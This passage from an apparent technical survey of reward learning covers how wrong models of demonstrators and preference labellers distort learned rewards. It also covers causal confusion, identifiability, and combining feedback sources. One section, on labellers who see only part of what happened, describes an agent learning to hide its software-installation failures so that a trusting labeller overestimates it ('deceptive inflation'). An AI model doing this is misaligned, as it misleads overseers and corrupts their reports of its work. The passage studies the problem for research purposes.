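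Freedman and colleagues also prove that the average loss can be exactly zero. This requires that the person would make the same choice from either set, and that the two sets are just as likely to occur the other way round. Swapping the sets turns a loss into an equal gain, so the two cancel. This is why the first two rows of the table are mirror images. Individual mistakes can still be harmful, and the symmetry the theorem assumes is doubtful in practice if people overlook options more often than learners do.

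They also tested a more realistic bias, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The learner wrongly assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. This assumption alone led the learner to infer a badly wrong reward, with a loss of 0.666.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which makes the case in the last row of the table less likely. This doesn't protect against the case in the fourth row, where the person overlooked the best route. A learner can detect some errors when the person does something its model treats as impossible, and it can then fall back on a safe policy or ask which options the person considered. It can't detect the error in the last row this way, because its model includes the medium route as an option.

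## How a wrong comparison model distorts the reward

Comparisons avoid several of the mistakes that a wrong demonstrator model causes. Three of the people in the previous section took the long route because of a false belief, short-sightedness or an overlooked turning. If they watch recordings of both routes and judge them by return, each will prefer the short one more often than not. They don't have to plan anything, and the learner knows which two options they considered. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out that false beliefs about how actions work lead to bad demonstrations but don't affect comparisons of two trajectories that have already happened.

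This protection disappears if people judge by regret, because they need to know what the best action would have been. Learning from comparisons also requires assumptions about how often labellers make mistakes, how they weigh the parts of a clip, and how much of the behaviour they saw.

### The wrong noise curve

The Boltzmann formula is only one way to turn a difference in return into a preference rate. As *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains, it corresponds to logistic noise in people's judgements, while an older model by Thurstone uses normally distributed noise. If the labeller's rates follow a curve $F$ and the learner assumes $\hat F$, the learner turns a true difference $d$ into

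$$\hat d = \hat F^{-1}(F(d))$$

The table shows two such mistakes. In the first, the labeller's choices follow the logistic curve with $\beta = 1$, but the learner assumes the standard normal curve. In the second, the learner assumes the right curve but doesn't account for a tenth of the labels being random guesses.

| True difference | Preference rate | Difference under a normal curve | Preference rate with guesses | Difference if the learner ignores guessing |
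|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.62 | 70.8% | 0.89 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.47 | 94.4% | 2.82 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 3.91 | 95.0% | 2.94 |

The normal curve approaches 100% much faster than the logistic one, so it shrinks large differences more than small ones, and the ratio between the first two differences falls from 5 to 4. Guessing has a stronger effect. If 10% of answers are guesses, half of those favour the worse option, so the better one never wins more than 95% of the time and no fitted difference can exceed $\log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$. True differences of 5 and 10 become almost indistinguishable. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by including a 10% chance of a random answer in their model.

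The better option still wins more than half the time in every row, so each pair keeps its correct order. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argues that the correct order is enough to choose the best of several language model responses, since any increasing transformation of the reward selects the same response.

Learning the correct order of the rewards isn't enough to decide on gambles like the earlier one. With a prize of 5, a loss of 1 and a safe option worth 0, the agent should gamble if the chance of the prize is above 16.7%. A learner that assumes the normal curve puts the threshold at 19.9%, and one that ignores guessing puts it at 23.9%. Both would wrongly refuse a gamble with an 18% chance of the prize.

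The learner can even rank options in the wrong order when it has to connect them through a chain of comparisons. Suppose option W is 6 better than Z and option X is 5 better than Z, with Y halfway between X and Z. People compare W with Z, X with Y and Y with Z, and a tenth of their answers are guesses. The learner infers that W is 2.90 better than Z, but that X is 2.01 better than Y and Y is 2.01 better than Z. This makes X 4.02 better than Z, so the learner wrongly ranks X above W. Comparing all pairs equally often would prevent this reversal, as long as the same noise curve applies to every pair.

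But equal sampling doesn't help when attention varies from pair to pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a Bradley-Terry fit can rank the second-best of three options first, even if people compare all three pairs equally often. Suppose people prefer A to B 52.5% of the time, A to C 55% and B to C 62.2%, perhaps because the difference between B and C is the easiest to see. Most people choose the better option in every pair, but B wins 54.9% of its comparisons and A only 53.7%. With equal sampling, the fit ranks options by their share of wins, so B comes first. The paper describes the fitted reward as approximately a least-squares compromise between inconsistent log-odds, and that compromise depends on how often each pair appears.

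Small errors in the noise curve do limited damage if the comparisons cover the reward well. The argument behind the bound that Hong and colleagues proved for demonstrations also applies here. For a linear reward with true weights $w$ and a Bradley-Terry fit $\hat w$ to unlimited data, it gives

$$\|\hat w - w\|^2 \le \frac{2}{m\lambda}\, D$$

where $D$ is the average KL divergence between the labeller's preference rates and those the model predicts at the true weights. $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix $\Sigma$ of feature differences, and $m$ is the smallest value of $p(1-p)$ that any weights under consideration predict for any pair. With one feature, a true difference of 1 and a tenth of guesses, the bound allows an error of 0.16 if the learner knows that the difference is between 0 and 2. The actual error is 0.11. If the pairs leave some direction uncovered, $\lambda$ is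 0 and the bound gives no protection.

### Wrong discounts and recency

Comparing whole trajectories doesn't protect against assuming the wrong discount. The person in the previous section who discounted at 0.89 behaved the same way under the original reward and its shaped version, and would also make the same comparisons between complete routes under both. A learner that assumes a discount of 0.9 therefore makes the same mistake from these comparisons as from demonstrations. Comparisons of single steps would distinguish the two rewards because they don't depend on the discount.

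Labellers may also remember the end of a clip better than its beginning. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark with simulated labellers, model this by scoring a clip of $H$ steps as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

Here the last step has full weight and earlier steps count for less, the reverse of ordinary discounting. Suppose two clips each have three steps, two of them uneventful. One clip starts with a collision worth −3, and the other ends with a collision worth −2.5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the labeller scores them −2.43 and −2.5 and prefers the clip with the worse collision. In a 50-step clip, the first step would have a weight of only 0.006.

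### Skipped pairs and ties

If labellers skip a pair because of what it shows, the preference rates for the remaining pairs stay the same, and the learner only loses coverage. But if they skip when they feel unsure, the remaining answers look too decisive. Suppose a labeller perceives the true difference plus logistic noise and skips whenever the sum is between −1 and 1. The learner then estimates a true difference of 1 as 1.43 and a difference of 5 as 5.98.

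Lee and colleagues include labellers who skip pairs in which both clips score badly, and others who declare a tie when the scores are close. *RIME* (2024) gives the threshold for ties as a tenth of the agent's current average return, scaled to the clip's share of the episode. If an agent's average return is 800, two clips that each cover a twentieth of the episode tie when their scores differ by less than 4. The threshold rises as the agent improves, so the same pair can change from a preference to a tie during training.

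Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both often performed poorly when the labeller followed the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$ or reversed 10% of otherwise perfect labels. Skips and ties did much less harm. On the harder walking task, they led to better results than perfect labels with a forced choice. One possible reason is that a tie indicates that two returns are close, while an error-free forced choice pushes the learner to separate them.

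These tests change one thing at a time, and their wrong labels are random. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated mistakes that depend on the clips. Some simulated labellers erred more often when two clips looked alike, and others when the clips differed in how much force the robot used. A third group reversed every label on the pairs that the current reward model scored most similarly. The share of wrong labels ranged from 10% to 40%.

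The filtering method from *RIME*, which tries to detect and remove wrong labels, learned much worse under some patterns of error that depended on a visible feature. Methods without any filter outperformed it in most settings. Such errors are usually harder to detect than random ones because they look like part of the person's preferences, though in one of the walking tasks the filter handled errors linked to force better than random ones. Language models acting as labellers also made mistakes resembling feature-dependent errors, so replacing people with a model doesn't avoid the problem.

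The damage also varies with the task. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) trained agents for 12 simulated users with different preferences about how a robot should move. With imperfect labels modelled on *B-Pref*, an ordinary reward model gave users lower satisfaction in two of four settings and higher in the other two. Each setting had only three runs, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

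### Labellers who see only part of what happened

Even a careful labeller can only judge what they see. In the model from *When Your AIs Deceive You*, they judge by the return they expect, and a learner that overlooks this takes it for the true one:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\xi) = \sum_{\xi'} B(\xi' \mid o(\xi))\, G(\xi')$$

where $o(\xi)$ is what the labeller sees of trajectory $\xi$, and $B$ is the probability they give to each trajectory that might have produced it.

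The earlier example of an agent that installs software shows the consequences. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 and skipping the installation 0. Half of all attempts succeed. The log again doesn't show whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure:

| Agent's choice | True expected return | Apparent return if the labeller suspects hiding 10% of the time | Apparent return if the labeller suspects it 90% of the time |
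|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | 0 | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| Attempt openly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attempt and hide errors | 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.75 |

The agent learns to hide its errors when the labeller is trusting. The paper calls this deceptive inflation, because the agent makes the labeller overestimate it. In this example, the agent stops hiding errors only if the labeller suspects it more than 80% of the time.

Too much suspicion can also make the agent choose badly. If only a tenth of attempts succeeded, attempting openly would be worth −3, and the agent should skip. But the suspicious labeller values a skip at −4.5, so the agent makes an open attempt that will probably fail, to show that it is hiding nothing. The paper calls this overjustification. It proves that if what happened fully determines what the labeller sees, a policy that wrongly looks optimal must have at least one of these two faults relative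 to a truly optimal policy that doesn't look optimal.

A learner that knows the labeller's beliefs can do better, but it may still lack information. A success leaves the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors. The comparisons therefore reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success, and a reward function can fit them even if it assigns an enormous value to success with errors hidden. The comparisons determine the return function only up to a constant plus any change that some reward function can produce and that averages to zero under the labeller's beliefs.

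The paper's experiments covered two software tasks with two belief settings each. The learner that ignored the labeller's limited view never found the optimal policy, while the one that modelled it found the optimal policy in three of the four settings. The researchers attribute one of these successes to luck, since several return functions fitted the data in that setting. They also prove that a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the returns if the data determine the returns up to a constant. Learning those beliefs from real people is harder, because nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a complex environment.

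The learner may also have incomplete observations. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* studies a learner that must estimate the hidden states in each trajectory before fitting a reward. More comparisons shrink one part of the paper's error bound but cannot remove the part that comes from a wrong model of the environment.

The bound requires the environment to be random enough for old errors to fade. The condition is $(1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi) < 1$, where $\kappa_P$ measures how much the possible next states from any two starting points overlap, and $\kappa_\Phi$ does the same for observations. For example, $\kappa_P = 0.8$ and $\kappa_\Phi = 0.5$ satisfy the condition because the left side is 0.5. In a deterministic building where different rooms lead to different places, $\kappa_P$ is 0 and the condition always fails. The learner may still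 estimate the states well there, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A reward model can predict nearly all of a person's choices and still reward the wrong thing. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one. If the person's choices imply that the large red box's reward is higher by 2, the learner might attribute 0.5 of that difference to size and 1.5 to colour. It would then give a small red box a reward 1 higher than a large blue one. The labels are all correct and the noise curve may be too, but size and colour never vary independently in the comparisons.

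Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found this problem in three simulated robot tasks. They fitted each reward model to 52,326 error-free comparisons, checked it on new comparisons and then trained an agent with it:

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
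|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, agents trained on the learned reward scored higher on it than agents trained on the true reward did, so they weren't simply failing to maximise it. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun because high speed was correlated with slightly higher rewards in the training data. In the feeding task, nearly all recordings showed the spoon approaching from the front, so the learned reward favoured moving the spoon farther and farther in that direction, even behind the person's head, instead of bringing it close to the mouth.

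Removing irrelevant features from the reward model's input helped the reaching robot considerably. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position, which the reward model needed. Leaving out a relevant feature also hurt performance. When the reward model's input didn't include the food, success in feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent with the same limited input succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward.

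Imperfect labels made these problems worse, even when they didn't lower the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons. Labellers who followed the Boltzmann formula and labellers who skipped bad pairs both produced reward models at least as accurate as those from perfect labels, but the agents trained on them were much worse. Skipping had helped in the experiments by Lee and colleagues. The results may differ because Lee and colleagues' agents kept collecting new comparisons as they learned, whereas Tien and colleagues used a fixed dataset, where a skipped kind of behaviour stays missing.

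Hwang and colleagues ask labellers to add a short reason, such as "because it picks up the large box". Their method splits the representation of each trajectory into a part that matches the reason and a remainder, and trains the reward model to predict the preference mainly from the first part. In tests that included swapping the colours of the boxes, the method was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives. The method depends on people knowing and stating their actual reasons.

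Learners can also pick up spurious features from demonstrations. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites work that found the same confusion in systems that imitate behaviour directly. If a demonstrator always carries the large red box, a learner can't tell whether size or colour matters.

### Testing both sources with the same errors

Ghosal and colleagues compared the two sources on a grid with four colours of tile, each with an unknown reward. They simulated people with different values of $\beta$ and gave each learner either five demonstrations or five comparisons. One learner assumed that $\beta$ was 1, while another estimated it beforehand from tasks with known rewards.

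Overestimating how careful people were did far more harm than underestimating it, for both demonstrations and comparisons. Suppose a labeller wrongly prefers the long route in the two-route example. A learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ gives this answer a probability of 17.7% under the true reward. One that assumes $\beta = 10$ gives it a probability of about one in 4.8 million, and so practically rules out the true reward. With unlimited data, a wrong $\beta$ would only change the scale of the reward, as described earlier. But here the learner had few answers and considered only rewards of a fixed overall size, so it couldn't correct the mistake by rescaling. Ghosal and colleagues recommend choosing a low $\beta$ when there is no good estimate of it.

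Even when people were equally careful with comparisons and demonstrations, comparisons were more informative when people were less careful (low $\beta$), and demonstrations were more informative when they were more careful (high $\beta$). Suppose only two of twenty routes reveal which floor a person likes. A careless demonstrator usually takes one of the other eighteen, but a comparison can show just the two revealing routes. A careful demonstrator's choice is evidence against all nineteen alternatives.

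Systematic biases don't consistently favour one source either. Short-sightedness affects both, unlike false beliefs about the environment. A learner that knew exactly how short-sighted the person was could recover the reward over a wider range of discounts from demonstrations than from comparisons. A demonstrator may act early to reach a distant reward, while a labeller who heavily discounts the end of a clip provides little information about the reward there. Estimating $\beta$ improved the results for short-sighted people with both sources, even though no value of $\beta$ describes them exactly, but it didn't help with demonstrators who were too optimistic about random outcomes.

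A study with seven people supported the advice to estimate $\beta$ separately for each source. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery, and estimating $\beta$ improved the rewards learned from demonstrations. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose which type of question to ask. The result might have been different with harder comparisons and easier controls.

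*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of simulated feedback on larger control tasks, with datasets of 10,000 clips. As noise increased, the correlation with the true reward fell more for rewards learned from comparisons than for rewards learned from demonstrations, though it started lower for demonstrations. This is weak evidence that demonstrations are more robust, because the noise altered the states and actions in demonstrations but the scores used to generate comparisons, and there is no obvious way to make the two equally severe. The learner also treated each demonstration as a clip that was better than random behaviour, so the experiment didn't test the planning models from the previous section.

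Low correlation with the true reward didn't necessarily mean bad behaviour, either. In one task, agents with poorly correlated rewards performed almost as well as experts. Potential shaping may be one reason. In another task, highly correlated rewards led to mediocre performance.

### Checks for a comparison dataset

Most of these faults leave traces that a researcher can look for before relying on the learned reward:

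1. **Check whether differences add up.** Have people judge three options in all three pairings many times. With a tenth of guesses, a true difference of 6 appears as 2.90, although its parts of 1 and 5 appear to add up to 3.71. Detecting this gap reliably takes about 600 labels per pair. A mismatch can also mean that attention varies between pairs.
2. **Measure guessing.** Include some pairs with an obvious answer. If people get 5% of them wrong, about a tenth of their answers are probably guesses, and the model should include that rate.
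3. **Try another noise curve.** Fit the reward again with a normal curve and with an allowance for guessing. If the agent's best policy changes, the decision depends on sizes that the labels don't establish securely.
4. **Move an event within a clip.** Show the same collision near the beginning and near the end. A labeller who judges by undiscounted return will be indifferent, and one who prefers the early collision probably gives more weight to recent steps.
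5. **Reveal what was hidden.** Show some labellers the full logs or extra camera angles for pairs they have already judged. If many answers change, the original labels measure appearances.
6. **Break up features that occur together.** Add pairs such as a large blue box and a small red one, then check the reward model's accuracy on these pairs separately.
7. **Label the trained agent's behaviour.** Compare its trajectories with known good ones and ask people which are better. Tien and colleagues' reward models would have failed this test despite their high accuracy on ordinary comparisons, because they preferred the spinning robot to the one that reached the target.

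## Deciding whether the remaining ambiguity matters and what data to add

Ambiguity in a learned reward is harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer for the intended use, in which case Skalse and colleagues say that the use tolerates the ambiguity. The same reward function can therefore be good enough for one purpose and useless for another.

### Finding the best policy

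Finding an optimal policy tolerates the most ambiguity about the reward function. Skalse and colleagues point out that an optimal demonstrator's trajectories leave the reward more ambiguous than almost any other source they study, yet still contain everything an agent needs to act optimally from the same start. Noisy demonstrations and noisy comparisons of whole trajectories leave less ambiguity, so they are also enough. Knox and colleagues proved that regret labels determine the optimal policies too.

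Error-free comparisons of outcomes show which is better but not by how much, so they don't show whether the agent should take a gamble. Comparisons of equal-length segments can't detect a constant added to the reward at every step, and that constant matters if the agent can end the episode early.

Optimal trajectories also don't show what to do in states the demonstrator never visited, which matters only if something puts the agent there.

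### Ranking policies

A designer who has to choose between several imperfect agents needs a reward that ranks policies correctly. Skalse and colleagues left open exactly how much ambiguity in the reward this allows, but their theorem on lotteries gives a sufficient condition. Every policy produces a lottery over trajectories, so two rewards that rank all lotteries the same way also rank all policies the same way. Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories determine the ranking of lotteries, even if $\beta$ is unknown. Skalse and Abate showed that Boltzmann-rational demonstrations also determine the ranking of policies.

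Error-free comparisons of trajectories may not be enough to rank policies, even in a deterministic task, because a policy can choose at random. For example, one agent might always take the medium route while another tosses a coin between short and long. The first has a return of −2.71 and the second averages −2.67, so the second is slightly better. If the medium route had a return of −2, the first agent would be better, but an error-free labeller would still rank the routes as short, medium, long.

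### Stating how much better one trajectory is

Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories give the difference between two returns if $\beta$ is known, and otherwise only the ratios between such differences.

In a deterministic task, Boltzmann-rational demonstrations with a known $\beta$ reveal the same differences in return as trajectory comparisons, provided that both trajectories start in the same state. With random transitions, they determine the average difference between two policies but not the difference between two individual runs. A company could safely use a reward learned this way to choose between two delivery robots, but not to pay human drivers by the trip, because the reward might add or subtract arbitrary amounts for luck.

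If the transition rule later changes, a reward function learned from noisy demonstrations may not even lead to the best policy. One learned from noisy comparisons of whole trajectories is still guaranteed to, as long as the discount stays the same and the agent can't reach new states.

### Measuring the worst case

The tolerance test gives only a yes or no answer. Lazzati and Metelli object that it is often hard to apply and does not distinguish a trivial loss from a disastrous one. They instead calculate how large a loss the ambiguity could cause.

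They start with the feasible set $\mathcal{F}$, which contains every reward that satisfies all the feedback. For each use, a loss $L(r,x)$ measures how bad the answer $x$ would be if $r$ were the true reward. If $x$ is a policy, the loss is how far its expected return falls below that of the best policy. If $x$ estimates a difference in return, the loss is the size of the error.

Most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli choose the answer with the smallest worst-case loss:

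$$x^* \in \arg\min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal{F}} L(r,x)$$

They call the worst-case loss of this answer the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use.

Suppose the learner in the earlier gamble knows that the safe outcome is worth 0 and the loss is worth −10, but knows only that the prize is worth between 9 and 11. The gamble is then worth between −0.5 and 0.5. Always gambling could fall 0.5 short of the better choice, and so could always playing safe. An agent that gambles half the time falls at most 0.25 short on average, which is the best possible guarantee. If the prize could be worth anything from 0 to 100, the agent should gamble 90% of the time, and it could fall 4.5 short on average. Both cases fail the tolerance test, but a designer might accept the first and not the second.

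This rule is cautious because it doesn't weight the rewards in the set by their probability. A learner with good reason to think the prize is probably 11 would do better on average by always gambling.

The policy comparisons that Lazzati and Metelli introduced can settle whether to gamble. If a person says that always gambling is better than always playing safe, the prize must be worth at least 10, so the worst-case loss of gambling falls to 0.

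The same rule can select a reward function when nobody yet knows how people will use it. The result is the centre of the feasible set, meaning the reward function whose greatest distance from any member of the set is as small as possible. This centre may not belong to the set, just as the centre of a ring is not part of the ring.

### An estimate with a guarantee

Lazzati and Metelli turned this approach into an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for estimating how much better one policy is than another. It finds the largest and smallest differences possible under the feasible rewards, returns the midpoint, and reports half the distance between them as the worst-case error. It accepts error-free comparisons of trajectories or policies, and demonstrations from people whose performance is within a stated distance of optimal. Only the demonstrations require a model of the environment, because the learner has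 to calculate how well the demonstrator could have done.

The amount of data needed provably grows roughly with $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error added by estimating policies and transitions from samples. The proof requires that some reward satisfy every constraint by a margin. No reward can do this if the learner treats a demonstration as exactly optimal, because no policy can outperform the best one. The learner therefore has to assume that the demonstrator may be somewhat suboptimal.

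In a small experiment with Rob-ReL, a simulated person called Alice valued three items on a three-lane road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The task was to estimate how much she preferred always steering right to always steering left, and the correct answer was 0.39. The learner received one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons, and knew the policies and transitions exactly. Rewards consistent with this data gave differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. Choosing an arbitrary feasible reward could have given an error as large as 1.64.

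The actual error was only 0.19, but the range includes 0, so the six pieces of feedback aren't enough to tell which policy Alice prefers. The calculation is useful here mainly for showing that more feedback is needed.

### When a second source must help

Two sources are incomparable if each can distinguish rewards that the other can't. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two incomparable sources always leaves less ambiguity than either alone. If sources $X$ and $Y$ are incomparable, some pair of rewards gives the same $X$ data but different $Y$ data. Adding $Y$ to $X$ separates that pair and never merges rewards that $X$ had separated, so the combination leaves less ambiguity than $X$ alone. The same argument with the sources swapped proves the result for $Y$.

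If unlimited data from $X$ already determine what $Y$ would show, adding $Y$ can't reduce the ambiguity. In the two-route example, Boltzmann-rational demonstrations and noisy comparisons of whole routes leave the same rewards possible, so the only reason to collect both is to save effort. Skalse and colleagues think most sources have similar ambiguities within one environment, and suggest collecting data in several environments.

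In the two-route example, comparisons of equal-length segments and optimal demonstrations each reveal something the other doesn't. Comparisons of single steps show that every step has the same reward, and a demonstration of the short route shows that this reward is negative. Together they leave only the scale of the reward unknown, so the learned reward ranks all policies correctly, which neither source could guarantee alone.

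The result is less tidy when the steps differ. Include the medium route, and let the step from Start to A have a reward of −2 while all others have −1. If $\beta$ is known, noisy comparisons of single steps now show that this step is worse than the others by 1, which leaves the reward $r$ of an ordinary step open. An optimal demonstrator takes the medium route:

| Ordinary step $r$ | Short | Medium | Long | Fits the demonstration |
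|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −4.8 | −5.42 | −6.878 | No |
| −1 (true) | −2.9 | −2.71 | −3.439 | Yes |
| −0.5 | −1.95 | −1.355 | −1.72 | Yes |
| +1 | 0.9 | 2.71 | 3.439 | No |

The demonstration limits $r$ to values between −1.235 and 0. That is enough to identify the best route, but not whether the short or the long route is second-best. The short route's advantage over the long one lies between −1 and 0.9, so the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is −0.05, which could be off by up to 0.95. Additional optimal demonstrations wouldn't narrow this range. Asking people to compare the short route with the long one would, because how often they prefer one to the other determines $r$.

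### Fitting both sources together

Researchers have usually combined the two sources by using them one after the other. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) report in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* that Ibarz and colleagues (2018) and Palan and colleagues (2019) learned from demonstrations first and then refined the result with comparisons. Brown and colleagues warn that the learner may forget what only the demonstrations showed.

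Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of six kinds of simulated feedback and averaged their predictions. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the average did as well as the best single kind of feedback. On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, it did no better than a typical single kind.

Averaging the models can go wrong because each fits only its own data. In the two-route example, a model trained on equal-length comparisons might give every step +1, which makes the long route better by 1.539. A model trained on demonstrations might give −1.539 to the step from Start to B and 0 to all others, which makes the short route better by 1.539. Their average gives both routes a return of 0.95. A model trained on both datasets could not give every step +1, because that reward contradicts the demonstrations.

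Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, fit a single reward model to demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops. Each kind of feedback has its own probability formula, such as the Boltzmann formula for comparisons, and training adds up the log-probabilities, so nobody has to choose weights for the different kinds. The scores below are for simulated feedback, with 0 for random behaviour and 100 for a policy trained on the true reward:

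| Task | Separate models, averaged | One joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld with sparse rewards | 94.1 | 100 |
| Gridworld with a cliff | 54.9 | 100 |
| Gridworld with a trap | 47.3 | 95.3 |
| Lunar Lander | 59.9 | 93.5 |

More kinds of feedback didn't always help. On Lunar Lander, demonstrations alone scored 115.7. Adding demonstrations also risks using a wrong model of the demonstrator. In two of the gridworlds, the joint model kept at least 90% of its score when the learner misjudged how people compared, rated or stopped the agent, but only 38% to 50% when the learner overestimated how careful the demonstrator was.

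Brown and colleagues turn demonstrations into a kind of comparison. Their method, LEOPARD, assumes that a person would choose the demonstration $\xi$ over every trajectory in the set $B$ of the agent's own attempts, with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta G(\xi)}}{e^{\beta G(\xi)} + \sum_{\xi' \in B} e^{\beta G(\xi')}}$$

If the demonstration is the short route and the agent has tried the medium and long ones, this probability is 60.3% under the original reward with $\beta = 1$. When $B$ contains only one attempt, the probability is the same as in an ordinary Boltzmann comparison. The learner fits the demonstrations and comparisons together after each round of training.

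They tested this on four simulated tasks with 16 runs each. The two-stage method learns from demonstrations with an earlier algorithm, DeepIRL, and then from comparisons. For DeepIRL and the two-stage method, the table gives the best of four training settings in each task. Higher scores are better:

| Data and method | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, LEOPARD | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
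| Demonstrations, LEOPARD | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Half of each, LEOPARD | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Demonstrations, DeepIRL | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |
| Half of each, two stages | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |

With the same mixture of data, LEOPARD did far better than the two-stage method on every task. The two-stage method even did worse than DeepIRL, which used only demonstrations but had twice as many of them. How a learner combines the two kinds of data can therefore matter more than whether it has both.

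### Less ambiguity or less data

A second source of data can improve results by ruling out rewards that the first could never rule out, or by reaching the same answer with less data. If unlimited data from the first source would have been enough to reach the same answer, the second source only saves data.

LEOPARD's results are mainly about saving data. The mixed runs used half of each single-source budget, so any advantage can't be due simply to more feedback. But the mixture shows no clear gain over demonstrations alone, since their scores are within two standard errors of each other on all four tasks. Brown and colleagues also gave every episode a fixed length, so the offset couldn't affect the best policy. The experiment therefore couldn't test for the benefit that demonstrations have in the two-route example.

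The large gain over comparisons alone on Cliff Walking probably comes from demonstrations leading straight to the goal, since the comparisons covered only the agent's own behaviour. The comparison-only agents scored almost exactly −250, which is what an agent scores if it avoids the cliff but never reaches the goal. Comparisons that included successful trips could have provided the same information as the demonstrations.

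Baur and colleagues also repeated their tests holding the total amount of feedback constant. On the continuous-control tasks, mixtures of sources matched or beat the best single source. In the gridworlds, taking all the feedback from one informative source was often better than dividing it among many, although some pairs of sources did best. Part of the joint model's advantage in the main gridworld results may therefore come from having more data.

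The joint model's learned rewards were the closest to the true ones in two of the three gridworlds and second-closest in the third. But the distance measure ignores constant shifts, so it can't show whether the demonstrations helped determine the offset.

The gains Merker and colleagues found are also savings in data, since both their method and the standard one started with demonstrations and then collected comparisons. Much of the improvement came from discarding misleading evidence about features the demonstrator had neglected, so combining sources can mean giving less weight to one of them.

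A clearer test of whether a second data source reduces ambiguity would add data from the first source until the results stopped improving, then add the second. The task should let the agent end episodes early, and the labels should come from segments of equal length.

### What to add

The table assumes plenty of data, an unchanged task and labellers who judge by return. "Noisy" means that choices follow the Boltzmann formula.

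| Intended use | Data available | Still missing | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the best policy | Optimal demonstrations | What to do in states the demonstrator never visited | Demonstrations that start in those states |
| Find the best policy | Noisy comparisons of equal-length segments | The offset, if the agent can change the episode's length | Pairs that end at different times, or demonstrations that reach the goal |
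| Find the best policy | Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | Which gambles are worth taking, if outcomes are random | Comparisons of policies or lotteries, or an optimal demonstration |
| Find the best policy or rank policies | Noisy demonstrations, or noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Nothing | Nothing |
| Rank policies | Optimal demonstrations | The order of the inferior policies | Noisy comparisons that include inferior trajectories |
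| Rank policies | Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | The relative sizes of the gaps | Comparisons of lotteries or policies |
| Say how much better one trajectory is | Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, $\beta$ known | Nothing | Nothing |
| Say how much better one trajectory is | Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, $\beta$ unknown | The unit | Labels from the same people on a pair with a known difference |
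| Say how much better one trajectory is | Noisy demonstrations, $\beta$ known | The value of luck and of different starting states | Noisy comparisons of trajectories with different outcomes and starts |
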